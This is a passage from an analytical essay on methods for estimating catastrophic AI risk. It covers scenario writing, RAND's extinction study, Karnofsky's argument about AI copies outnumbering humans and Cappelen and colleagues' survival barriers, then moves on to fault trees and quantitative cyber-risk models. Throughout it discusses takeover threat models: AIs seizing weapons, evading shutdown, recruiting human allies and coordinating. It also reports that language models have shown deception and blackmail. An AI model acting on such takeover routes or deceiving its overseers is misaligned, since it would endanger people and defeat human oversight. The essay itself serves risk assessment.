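Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters (people who price insurance) estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. An agency adds these figures to a running estimate of the total risk, publishes the results, and commissions another story if it seems worth the cost.

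They express the benefit as the error of an analyst who skips the exercise. Let λ be the rate at which an imagined type of catastrophe occurs, ξ its average loss, and π the chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. The expected error in that analyst's estimate of losses is

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

For example, suppose underwriters expect a certain type of catastrophe once a century, with an average loss of $50 billion. The expected loss is $0.5 billion a year. If the analyst has a 30% chance of thinking of this type of catastrophe unaided, the formula gives an average underestimate of $0.35 billion a year.

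However, the formula compares the analyst with the underwriters, who may also be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no "reality check" on losses from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. They allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that these errors average out to zero. Errors in estimated probabilities may not, because the conjunction fallacy could lead readers of detailed stories to err in the same direction.

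The authors expect that separating writers from underwriters will help, since a sceptical underwriter can give a frightening story a very low probability. This may prevent writers from exaggerating the importance of their own work. But the forecasters in Istanbul hadn't written the story about Poland either, and it still seems to have swayed them. A better safeguard might be to ask a second group of underwriters to estimate the probability of the outcome without seeing the story, and investigate any large difference between the two groups' estimates.

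Analysts also can't tell how much they have failed to imagine by writing more stories. Carpenter and colleagues concede that analysts who speculate regularly could become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed, while a less diligent analyst might assume that the unknown part is very large. Analysts may also double count risks, because two stories about the same blackout with different culprits may overlap. The method is better suited to finding neglected harms than to calculating the total risk.

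### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, used scenarios for a different purpose in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, Lathrop and Moon began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would want to, and did not count the collapse of civilisation if anyone survived.

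The team examined three cases.

The researchers considered what would happen if an AI could launch all of the world's nuclear warheads, of which there are more than 12,000. They concluded that some people would probably survive, because humans are too numerous and dispersed, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their finding that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

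The researchers couldn't determine whether engineered diseases were a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle for the AI would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.

The researchers thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction because people could move to cooler regions. But deliberately mass-producing much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, they called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but acknowledged it was unclear what part AI would play.

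The team also identified four things an AI would need to succeed: extinction as its objective, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it. Vermeer says that an AI lacking any of them would fail, but that someone could plausibly build one that had all four, perhaps by accident. He concludes that it would be very hard for an AI to cause extinction, though not completely impossible.

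The last requirement shows how describing a sequence of events can expose an assumption. A person who claims that AI could kill everyone may never have considered who would run the power stations afterwards. The RAND team had to consider this because their scenarios continued beyond the collapse of society, and they concluded that the infrastructure AI now relies on would almost certainly shut down.

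One sound scenario would have settled the question, but a failed search doesn't show that extinction is impossible. The failure is still evidence, and its strength depends on how good the search was. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% belief that a workable route exists. If the researchers had a 60% chance of finding such a route, their failure should lower that belief to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29

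or 29%. If they had only a 10% chance of finding it, the belief should fall only to about 47%.

In the nuclear case, the researchers assumed that the AI controlled every warhead in the world and argued that even this would not be enough to cause extinction. This is stronger than a failed search for scenarios because the argument applies however the AI gained control of the warheads. If their estimates of the effects are right, they have ruled out every scenario in which nuclear weapons alone cause extinction, but not those in which nuclear war is one of several causes. The researchers say that a capable adversary might combine methods.

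Critics of the study have questioned its choice of cases. They argue that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods that human researchers had already considered, and that guessing the plans of something much more intelligent is a poor way to establish what it could do. In terms of the calculation above, they believe the team had little chance of finding the route that matters. The objection is much weaker against the nuclear finding, which doesn't depend on guessing the AI's plan.

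They also object that an AI could take control without killing everyone first. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, out of a national population of roughly 9 million. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it needed to cause extinction by any means. Leaving out this possibility is a serious omission if readers take the study as an assessment of AI risk in general, though the researchers deliberately asked a narrower question. But the Germans had an army ready to occupy the Netherlands, so anyone who relies on the Dutch example still needs to explain how an AI would enforce a surrender.

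### Grading AI 2027

Readers can also check a detailed story against events as time passes. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes how AI might develop over the following years, often month by month. In one of its two endings, AI systems kill almost everyone. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the quantities they could measure had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

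If that pace continued, events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around mid-2029. Nobody could make such a correction to the claim that AI might one day escape human control, because it gives no dates.

The grades are limited evidence. Lifland and Kokotajlo were marking their own work and had to judge whether loosely worded predictions had come true. More importantly, the predictions for 2025 were mostly about matters such as test results, spending and the usefulness of AI assistants, while the steps the catastrophe depends on come later in the story. A good record on the early steps makes Lifland and Kokotajlo more credible as forecasters of AI progress, but it is weak evidence that an AI system would try to seize power or would succeed if it tried.

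### Choosing defences without helping attackers

A story can help people decide what to protect even if it never comes true. Carpenter and colleagues want writers to include pivotal steps, meaning points where someone could have prevented the catastrophe by acting differently. An official who reads the story can ask who would be in a position to act, and whether they would have the authority and equipment to do so.

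RAND has run exercises of this kind with invented crises. In one about a robot insurgency, participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). The capabilities proposed in another, "Viral Uplift", included monitoring the spread of AI technology, better biological surveillance and stronger intelligence work (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2026, part of the same series).

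The two lists show how easily the story can shape the defences people propose. Participants who imagined robots wanted stronger infrastructure, while those whose story had a biological theme proposed biological surveillance. A government that had run only one exercise could mistake its list for a general plan.

A sensible response is to compare several stories and favour the measures that recur. Dubber and Lazar also recommend more resilient infrastructure, including backup systems that don't depend on computers, even though their story is about military cyber agents. Vermeer's recommendations in Scientific American include better pandemic surveillance, which overlaps with the proposals from Viral Uplift, though this overlap is less impressive because both come from RAND. But backup systems and disease surveillance would be useful against many threats, including some that nobody has described,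 so their value doesn't depend on any one story being right.

Publishing the steps of an attack could also help someone carry it out. Dubber and Lazar recognised this problem and added a footnote discouraging independent researchers from using their paper as a guide to building such an agent at home, though a footnote is unlikely to stop anyone determined. Carpenter and colleagues, however, want the agency to publish its stories so that others can learn from them.

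Defenders and attackers often need different details, which reduces the conflict between informing defenders and keeping information from attackers. The Atlanta scenario gives the explosion's location and the wind direction because insurers need both to estimate losses, but it doesn't explain how the attackers obtained the radioactive material. An analyst can often publish the consequences in detail and share the method only with people who need to check it. However, outsiders then have to trust someone else's judgement that the attack would work, which is often the point in dispute.

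### Harms that don't form a chain

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a more basic objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which is that a chain of events poorly describes how accidents happen in complex systems. Investigators have to decide where the chain begins, and they tend to stop at a convenient cause, such as an operator's mistake, so they may never identify the pressures that made the mistake likely. Leveson prefers to treat safety as a problem of control, and asks why managers, regulators and machines failed to keep the system within safe limits.

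The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, shows how multiplying probabilities can understate a risk. The plant had several safeguards, including a refrigeration unit, a device for neutralising escaping gas and a flare tower for burning it off. An analyst who treated them as independent would have multiplied their chances of failing and concluded that they were very unlikely to all fail together. But years of cost-cutting and poor maintenance had weakened them all, and they failed on the same night. A list of the failures in order would leave out this shared cause.

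The objection applies more to chains of events than to scenarios in general. Leveson's own method of hazard analysis begins with the losses people want to prevent and the controls that should prevent them, but its final step is to write scenarios that explain how those controls could fail. An analyst of AI risk could do the same and include commercial pressure or weak supervision in the scenario alongside the AI system's actions.

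Slow harms are harder to describe as a story. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux discusses how people might gradually lose the ability to set and pursue their own goals. He worked on a model of this process with Alvin Moon, who co-wrote the extinction study. Boudreaux warns that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when the loss occurs. Each step could feel like a convenience, until AI had shaped all the options people had. Carpenter and colleagues' method would miss much of this because it deliberately counts only sudden catastrophes.

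One alternative is to monitor the condition of the whole system. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, including Moon, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. In principle, such indicators could reveal a dangerous trend without anyone predicting the order of events. But someone would still have to decide what level of each indicator is dangerous, which requires at least a rough idea of the harm that would follow.

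## Theoretical arguments from capabilities, barriers and limits

Researchers can reason about whether a harm could happen from only a rough idea of it, without specifying a sequence of events. Some start from what an AI system would be able to do. Others start from what might stop it, or from the energy, money and time the harm would take. But the premises of these arguments are very broad, and a reader can easily accept one without noticing how much it assumes.

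### Amodei's four properties

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, discusses how AI systems might turn on humanity. He writes, "We don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens". He thinks four properties together make the danger credible: intelligence, agency (acting on one's own to complete tasks), coherence (sticking to a purpose over time) and poor controllability.

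He starts by observing that AI models already develop many strange and unwanted behaviours. Some fraction of these will be coherent and persistent, and some fraction will be destructive. As models become more capable, the possible damage grows from harm to individuals to, perhaps, harm to everyone. He suggests several ways this could begin, though his argument doesn't depend on any one of them. A model might learn from science fiction to expect that AIs rebel, take a moral idea to an extreme, or conclude that it is in a video game that it wins by defeating all the other players.

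Amodei rejects the claim, made by many people who worry about AI, that catastrophe can be shown from first principles to be inevitable, or even probable. They argue that power helps with almost any goal, so training a model on many different tasks will teach it to seek power. Amodei thinks they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. They assume that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day greatly underestimate how often neat theories about these systems are wrong.

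His own argument is also fairly abstract, and people can dispute each property:

- **Intelligence.** Amodei has in mind a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He accepts that progress may be much slower than he expects.
- **Agency.** Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, cite the researcher Eric Drexler, who thinks developers can build advanced AI without giving it goals of its own. Others reply that systems with goals are better at complex tasks, so developers will want them. Companies already sell AI agents, which makes this premise fairly easy to accept.
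- **Coherence.** If models are as psychologically messy as Amodei believes, their unwanted behaviour may be short-lived. He points out that models become more coherent as they take on longer tasks. But a model that can concentrate on a week's programming doesn't necessarily have a lasting wish to harm anyone.
- **Poor controllability.** Developers decide how to build AI systems, and a catastrophe would be bad for business. Bales and colleagues answer that developers may not foresee what they have taught a system to do. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, circled endlessly to collect them and never finished the race. Amodei adds that language models have shown deception and blackmail.

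Coherence is the least settled of the four properties, because Amodei's evidence about messy motivations is in tension with his conclusion. The argument also needs a fifth property, sufficient power, since a brilliant, determined and uncontrollable person has the other four but is too weak alone to threaten humanity. Amodei supplies that power by imagining 50 million such minds working together, so much of the danger comes from their number.

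### Karnofsky's argument from the number of AI workers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity through their numbers, even if they were no smarter than people. He assumes that a system can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and that training it takes far more computing power than running it. Its developer could then use the training hardware to run a huge number of copies.

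Karnofsky supposes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run a single copy for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money that pays for more.

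The division is correct, but the inputs are uncertain. Karnofsky adapted them from a report by Ajeya Cotra. His figure for the computing needed to run each AI is a tenth of her central estimate, and using hers would reduce the AI population to about 30 million. His figure for the computing used in training is about ten times what her report expected to be available by 2036, the date he assumes. He says her central assumptions would give an even larger population, though at a later date.

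The price was also a problem. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2021, so 10³⁰ operations would have cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's annual output. One critic initially wrote that this exceeded the net wealth of the world, but a reader pointed out the arithmetic error.

A large number of copies matters only if they work together. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that they do, and leaves for later the question of why they would turn against humans. Copies of the same model might cooperate easily because they are so similar, but nobody can infer that from how many there are.

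The copies would also have to survive attempts to shut them down. Karnofsky gives a rough reply, that they could recruit human allies and obtain their own servers, and that competing AI companies would offer little protection if all their AIs cooperated. Critics add that hundreds of millions of new workers would be hard to organise, and that turning their ideas into products or weapons would require factories and physical testing.

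The argument gives good reason to think that an AI population could be dangerous without superhuman intelligence, but it doesn't show that a takeover is feasible unless the assumptions about cooperation and shutdown also hold.

### Chess and the claim that most paths end the same way

The novice who can be sure of losing to Magnus Carlsen can be even surer of losing to a chess engine. Under the rating system that chess players use, someone rated D points below an opponent has an expected score per game of

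1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. An amateur rated 1,100 is 2,449 points below Stockfish 14, an engine rated about 3,549, and can expect to score about one point in 1.3 million games. The calculation doesn't involve a single move.

Yudkowsky and Soares reason about AI in a similar way. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story about an AI called Sable, although they expect the details to be wrong. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they explain that their case rests on the general arguments and that Sable's route is one of many. They write that "[w]hen almost all pathways have the same endpoint, that endpoint is predictable".

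The claim that almost all possible futures end in ruin is hard to assess because it is unclear what "almost all" means. A physicist can predict that gas will spread through a room without tracking any molecule, because known laws make it possible to compare the number of spread-out arrangements with the number of bunched-up ones. Nobody has a comparable way to count futures. Even if ninety-five of a hundred imagined futures end in ruin, the other five could be more probable than those ninety-five combined. An author can also change the proportion by splitting one bad ending into ten versions.

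Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write a detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories make the AI either unrealistically powerless or unrealistically easy to align, meaning to give the goals its developers intend. The exercise is a useful test of doubters' assumptions, but if they disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how hard alignment is, writing more stories won't settle it.

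The chess comparison tacitly assumes that both players start with equal forces. An amateur rated about 1,100 tested unequal starts by playing Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. The engine lost nine games out of ten without its queen and about half without two bishops. When it was missing a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before the amateur drew one, and he needed about 30 more games to win. It won every game when it was missing a knight.

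This was a small, informal experiment with one player, who improved during it. Stockfish also wasn't designed to start at a disadvantage, and an engine trained for handicap games would probably do better. Even so, the results show that a large enough advantage in resources can overcome an enormous difference in skill.

The rook games show that a player can have an advantage without being able to use it. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had often won back the lost material. Similarly, governments' armies would be of limited use against an AI system if nobody could agree where to send them until it was too late.

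Chess also has fixed rules, whereas in the real world only physical laws are fixed in that sense. Passwords, contracts and chains of command hold only while people and machines enforce them, and a clever opponent may find ways around them. Each side's starting resources depend largely on human choices, including how many copies of an AI companies run, which machines they connect to those copies and how soon someone notices a problem. An AI caught early in a single data centre would be at a far greater disadvantage than a chess player without a queen. In Karnofsky's scenario, where AI workers are spread throughout the economy, humans might be the ones who start at a disadvantage.

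People also disagree about how much of an advantage intelligence gives outside chess. Anyone who plays noughts and crosses carefully can draw against any machine, because the game is too simple for extra skill to matter. Yudkowsky's supporters argue that the real world is far more complicated than chess, so a smarter player has more ways to win. Critics reply that it is also more uncertain, and that even an extremely intelligent forecaster would struggle to predict the weather on a particular day next year.

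### Four ways humanity might survive

An assessor can also ask which barriers would have to prevent a harm, and how reliable each one is. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) apply this approach to the destruction of humanity by AI. They consider a period of a few thousand years, and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. They identify four main ways humanity could survive, and argue that each faces serious difficulties.

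In a **technical plateau**, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this will happen because more computing power has reliably improved AI models. They add that large numbers of human-level systems could be dangerous even if it did. Sceptics reply that today's methods may never produce good planning, or that developers may run out of human-written data. Cappelen and colleagues think such obstacles are more likely to last decades than millennia.

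In a **cultural plateau**, humanity bans the development of such systems. Countries and companies have strong incentives to keep going, and each fears that rivals will continue if it stops. An accident might persuade them to agree to a ban, much as the Hindenburg disaster ended the airship industry. But air pollution kills about 7 million people a year, and countries have not generally banned the devices that cause it.

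**Alignment** would mean that powerful AI systems exist but have no reason to destroy humanity, for example because they are indifferent to people. Cappelen and colleagues expect conflict over scarce resources and over who controls the AIs. The philosopher Rory Svarc objects that countries also have conflicting goals and don't usually annihilate each other. Cappelen and colleagues reply that deterrence restrains countries, and that humans may be unable to deter a much more powerful AI.

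Oversight would mean that people can detect and disable any system that tries to destroy them. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, so small risks add up over a long period. For example, a constant annual risk of 0.1% becomes a 63% risk over 1,000 years. Better AI could improve oversight, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods when new capabilities outpace safeguards.

They then calculate the chance that all four barriers fail:

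P(destruction) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

Each s is the chance that a barrier works if the earlier ones have failed. The table shows their results for several imaginary people.

| Barrier | Pessimist | Fan of a cultural plateau | Fan of alignment | Moderate optimist | Strong optimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Cultural plateau | 10% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
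| Alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Oversight | 10% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **66%** | **48%** | **22%** | **6%** | **0.01%** |

The estimated risk varies widely, from 32% to 81%, even if each barrier is given only a 5% to 25% chance of holding (the preprint gives the lower figure as 24%, apparently by mistake). The calculation is more useful for showing what an optimist must believe than for estimating the risk. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful still needs alignment or oversight to work at least 75% of the time to keep the total risk below 5%.

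The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. For example, aligned AIs might restrain misaligned ones. Any missing story would make the true risk lower, so the method gives an upper bound. Carlsmith's estimate may instead be too low, because it covers one type of catastrophe and may miss others. Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's point and are willing to add his example as a fifth story, but they doubt that their estimates are much too high.

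### When barriers fail together

Safety engineers often picture barriers as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists this layered approach, known as defence in depth, among its core safety principles. The layers give less protection when one cause can defeat several of them, as poor maintenance did at Bhopal.

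Suppose there is a 50% chance of an intense race between AI companies. Each of the four barriers has an 80% chance of failing if the race happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Taken alone, each barrier fails half the time, as the moderate optimist believes. But the chance that they all fail is

0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.206

or about 21%, more than three times the moderate optimist's 6%. Once one barrier has failed, a race is more likely to be under way, so the next barrier's chance of failing rises from 50% to 68%. Cappelen and colleagues' formula allows for this, because each estimate assumes that the earlier barriers have failed. The danger is that people will fill it in with estimates they made for each barrier separately.

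Some of the barriers in the survival stories depend on one another. Cappelen and colleagues say that an AI in conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to oversee. They also describe a case in which one barrier weakens another. A safety system prevents an AI from destroying a small city, so governments see no need for a ban, and ten years later a more powerful AI gets past the safety system. An assessor who simply counted the safety system as an extra layer would miss this.

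### Physical, economic and time limits

A limit is a bottleneck that nobody can get past, because there isn't enough of something that every route needs. RAND's argument about nuclear extinction relied on such a limit, the number of warheads. The analyst also needs to show that the shortage will last.

Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs could operate from a relatively small space, possibly underground. If chips perform 10¹² operations per joule, roughly what leading AI chips can do, a copy that needs 10¹⁴ operations a second would use 100 watts. 300 million copies would then use 30 gigawatts, about as much as 30 large nuclear reactors produce. This energy limit rules out hiding 300 million copies in a bunker. It doesn't rule out hiding a million copies, which would need only 100 megawatts, or having copies do ordinary work in company data centres, where they wouldn't need to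 hide.

Economic limits tend to weaken over time. No company could have paid $10 trillion for Karnofsky's training run in 2021, when the most valuable companies were worth only a few trillion. If the price of computing halves every two and a half to four years, the same run would cost between about $160 billion and $740 billion in 2036. An analyst who ruled out a harm as too expensive would therefore need to state how long it would remain so.

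Time can also be a limit, because thinking faster speeds up only part of most projects. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but accepts that the physical world may slow it down. If a project takes two years of thought and ten years of physical work, an AI that thinks 100 times faster would still need just over ten years. The analyst should check why the physical work takes so long. New medicines often take more than a decade to reach patients, partly because of trials and regulations that a criminal would ignore.

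### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

An argument from limits may conclude that a harm is almost impossible, but the argument itself could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. A risk report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion has estimated only P(X|A).

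Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

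The three researchers suggest checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. If T, M and C mean that each of these is good enough for the purpose, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

In the bunker example, the theory is the physics of energy, which is extremely reliable, and the calculation is simple. The model is much weaker, because nobody knows how many operations a human-level AI needs. If the model has a 90% chance of being adequate, the whole argument can't be more than 90% reliable. Suppose the argument implies that some harm is impossible, but the harm would have a 5% chance of happening if the argument were wrong. The analyst should then put the risk at about 0.5% rather than zero.

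Ord and colleagues argue that uncertainty about an argument is more likely to raise a tiny risk estimate than to lower it, because almost any alternative is higher. The same uncertainty tends to lower estimates close to 100%. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, if sound, implies a 99% chance of catastrophe. A reader who thinks it has a 60% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 10% if it is not, should arrive at about 63%.

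The formula does not determine P(X|not A), which is often the number people disagree about most in debates about AI. Someone who already fears a catastrophe can choose a high value and make any reassuring argument look weak, so the choice of value needs its own evidence.

A second argument can help if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. The risk in the earlier example then falls to about two in a billion. But if there is a one in ten thousand chance that both rest on the same mistaken assumption, the risk is about one in ten million, or about 50 times higher.

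## Causal models that do not depend on one story

Two routes to a harm can share a hidden weakness. Engineers look for such overlaps by drawing many routes in one diagram and marking what each requires. An analyst can do the same for a class of AI-enabled harm without specifying who causes it or the order of events.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the harm, called the top event, and works backwards to the conditions that could cause it. These conditions are connected by AND gates, which require every condition to hold, and OR gates, which require at least one.

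Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an AI-enabled attack could black out a region for more than a day. In a very simple tree, the attackers must get into the electricity company's network, they must know how to operate its control systems, and the company's staff must fail to restore power by hand. There are two ways into the network, a stolen password or an unknown software flaw:

blackout = (password OR flaw) AND control knowledge AND failed recovery

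A minimal cut set is a combination of conditions that produces the top event, with nothing in it that the attackers could do without. This tree has two:

- password, control knowledge, failed recovery
- flaw, control knowledge, failed recovery

Neither set includes a culprit, a date or an order of events, so each covers a huge number of stories. Control knowledge and failed recovery appear in both sets, so if either is hard to achieve, it is a bottleneck. Fixing the software flaw would rule out only one set.

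The analyst can also put numbers on the tree. Say the chances are 30% for a stolen password, 10% for a flaw, 20% for control knowledge and 25% for failed recovery, all independent. The chance of a blackout is then

(1 − 0.7 × 0.9) × 0.2 × 0.25 ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9%. If AI raised the chance that attackers have control knowledge by 50 percentage points, to 70%, the result would be three and a half times as high. The same increase in the chance of finding a flaw would only about double it, because attackers already have another way in.

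According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of fault trees was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its engineers combined fault trees with event trees, which run forwards from an initial failure, such as a loss of coolant, and branch wherever a safety system or operator might succeed or fail.

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum applied fault trees to AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2016). Their top event is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, and they focus on AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. The conditions below the top event concern both the AI and the people who research, develop and manage it. They also marked points where someone could intervene. They took the model's structure from published work on superintelligence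 and offered it as a foundation for later estimates.

The choice of top event limits what a tree can cover. A tree about superintelligence leaves out Karnofsky's scenario, in which hundreds of millions of AI workers defeat humanity without being any smarter than people. An analyst who relied on the 2016 model would miss this scenario even if they estimated its branches carefully.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts and combine their failure rates, as an engineer can with a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers. The model may also fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. This is a serious problem for assessing harms that begin inside the AI system, such as a loss of control. It matters less for the blackout tree, where the analyst needs to know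 whether AI can supply what attackers lack, but not how the model works internally.

### Searching from capabilities and from consequences

A tree contains only the branches that someone thought to draw, and the mechanics who judged an incomplete tree of car faults barely noticed what was missing. Wisakanto and colleagues try to make the search for branches more systematic. Instead of starting from well-known attacks, assessors work through a catalogue of what they call aspects, in four categories:

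- **Capabilities** are what the AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software.
- **Domain knowledge** is what it knows about a field, such as industrial control systems.
- **Affordances** are what its surroundings allow it to do. An AI agent with an account on a company's network has more of them than a chatbot does.
- **Impact domains** are the parts of society that could suffer, such as healthcare or the water supply.

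According to Jackson and colleagues, assessors examine how each aspect could act as a bottleneck and how it interacts with the others. They also consider the hazards that arise if the system is good at a task and if it is bad at it. For example, an AI that is good at running power stations could help an attacker shut one down, while one that is bad at it could cause a blackout if an electricity company relied on it. A collection of attack stories would probably leave out the accidental blackout, because it involves no attacker.

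Assessors trace causes in both directions. They might work forwards from the ability to find software flaws to the electricity companies, banks and hospitals it could affect, or backwards from a failure of the water supply to everything that could cause it. Working backwards might identify causes that few people would think of if they started from a list of alarming capabilities, such as a shortage of treatment chemicals after an AI purchasing system made a mistake.

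Wisakanto and colleagues sort likelihood and severity into broad bands, because there is too little data for precise figures. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote the formula they suggest for likelihood:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Multiplying invented values of 80%, 10% and 5% gives 0.4%. If the chance of misuse, set here at 10%, could as easily be 5% or 20%, the result lies between 0.2% and 0.8%, which is still within a band from 0.1% to 1%. The formula covers only misuse, so the accident at the power station would need a different one.

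The drawback of such a thorough search is the number of results. Murray and colleagues call the choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming. If each category had just ten entries, there would be 10,000 ways to pick one from each. Whoever decides which of these deserve attention may well fall back on familiar stories. The search can also miss a hazard that doesn't fit the catalogue. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method can guarantee safety, and recommend leaving a generous margin for unforeseen risks.

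Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), Leveson's method of hazard analysis, to search for inadequate constraints. For example, a constraint might forbid AI agents from changing a power station's settings without an operator's approval. Analysts map who or what enforces each constraint and what information that person or machine receives. They then ask whether a control action could be missing, harmful in some circumstances, badly timed, or too short or too long. Touzet and colleagues include STPA among the engineering techniques that analysts could adapt to AI.

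An operator who has to approve 500 changes an hour may approve them all without looking. The approval step would then fail to stop a dangerous change, whether it came from a hacker, a faulty model or a tired engineer, so an analyst can find this weakness without knowing the source.

### A method that puts a price on attacks

These searches can identify hazards but don't measure them. Murray and colleagues, mostly from the research organisation SaferAI, designed their method to produce numerical estimates. They first describe each possible attack by its actor, target and type. For cyberattacks, existing lists of all three give 560 combinations. They narrow these down by considering which attacks have happened before, which are plausible and where AI is likely to help.

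For each remaining scenario, they estimate

annual damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimate the four factors for attackers who use little or no AI. They then choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to indicate AI capability, and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Finally, they run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and combines them. The result is a range of possible damage with a probability for each part of the range.

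As with Carlsmith's premises, modest changes to several factors can combine to produce a large change in the result. Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI increases these figures to 60 groups, five attempts, 8% and $2.2 million, the expected damage more than doubles to about $53 million, although no single factor rises by more than 60%.

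Murray and colleagues had to decide how finely to divide each attack. Small steps are easier to match with a benchmark and show where a defence would help. But an expert asked only whether a state's hackers would get into a network can allow for methods nobody has listed, and analysts lose those methods when they break the question into specific ones. Experts may also picture different attacks when they judge separate steps, so the combined figure may not describe any attack that could happen.

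The team relied on specialists to catch mistakes. To test this, they secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it is only one reviewer, and he was checking estimates for attacks without AI, where there is much more experience to draw on.

### What the cyber models found

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios. They range from phishing (sending deceptive messages) by amateurs to espionage by states, and include sabotage of small and large infrastructure facilities. To estimate the chance of success, the team divided each attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. Every tactic they included has to succeed:

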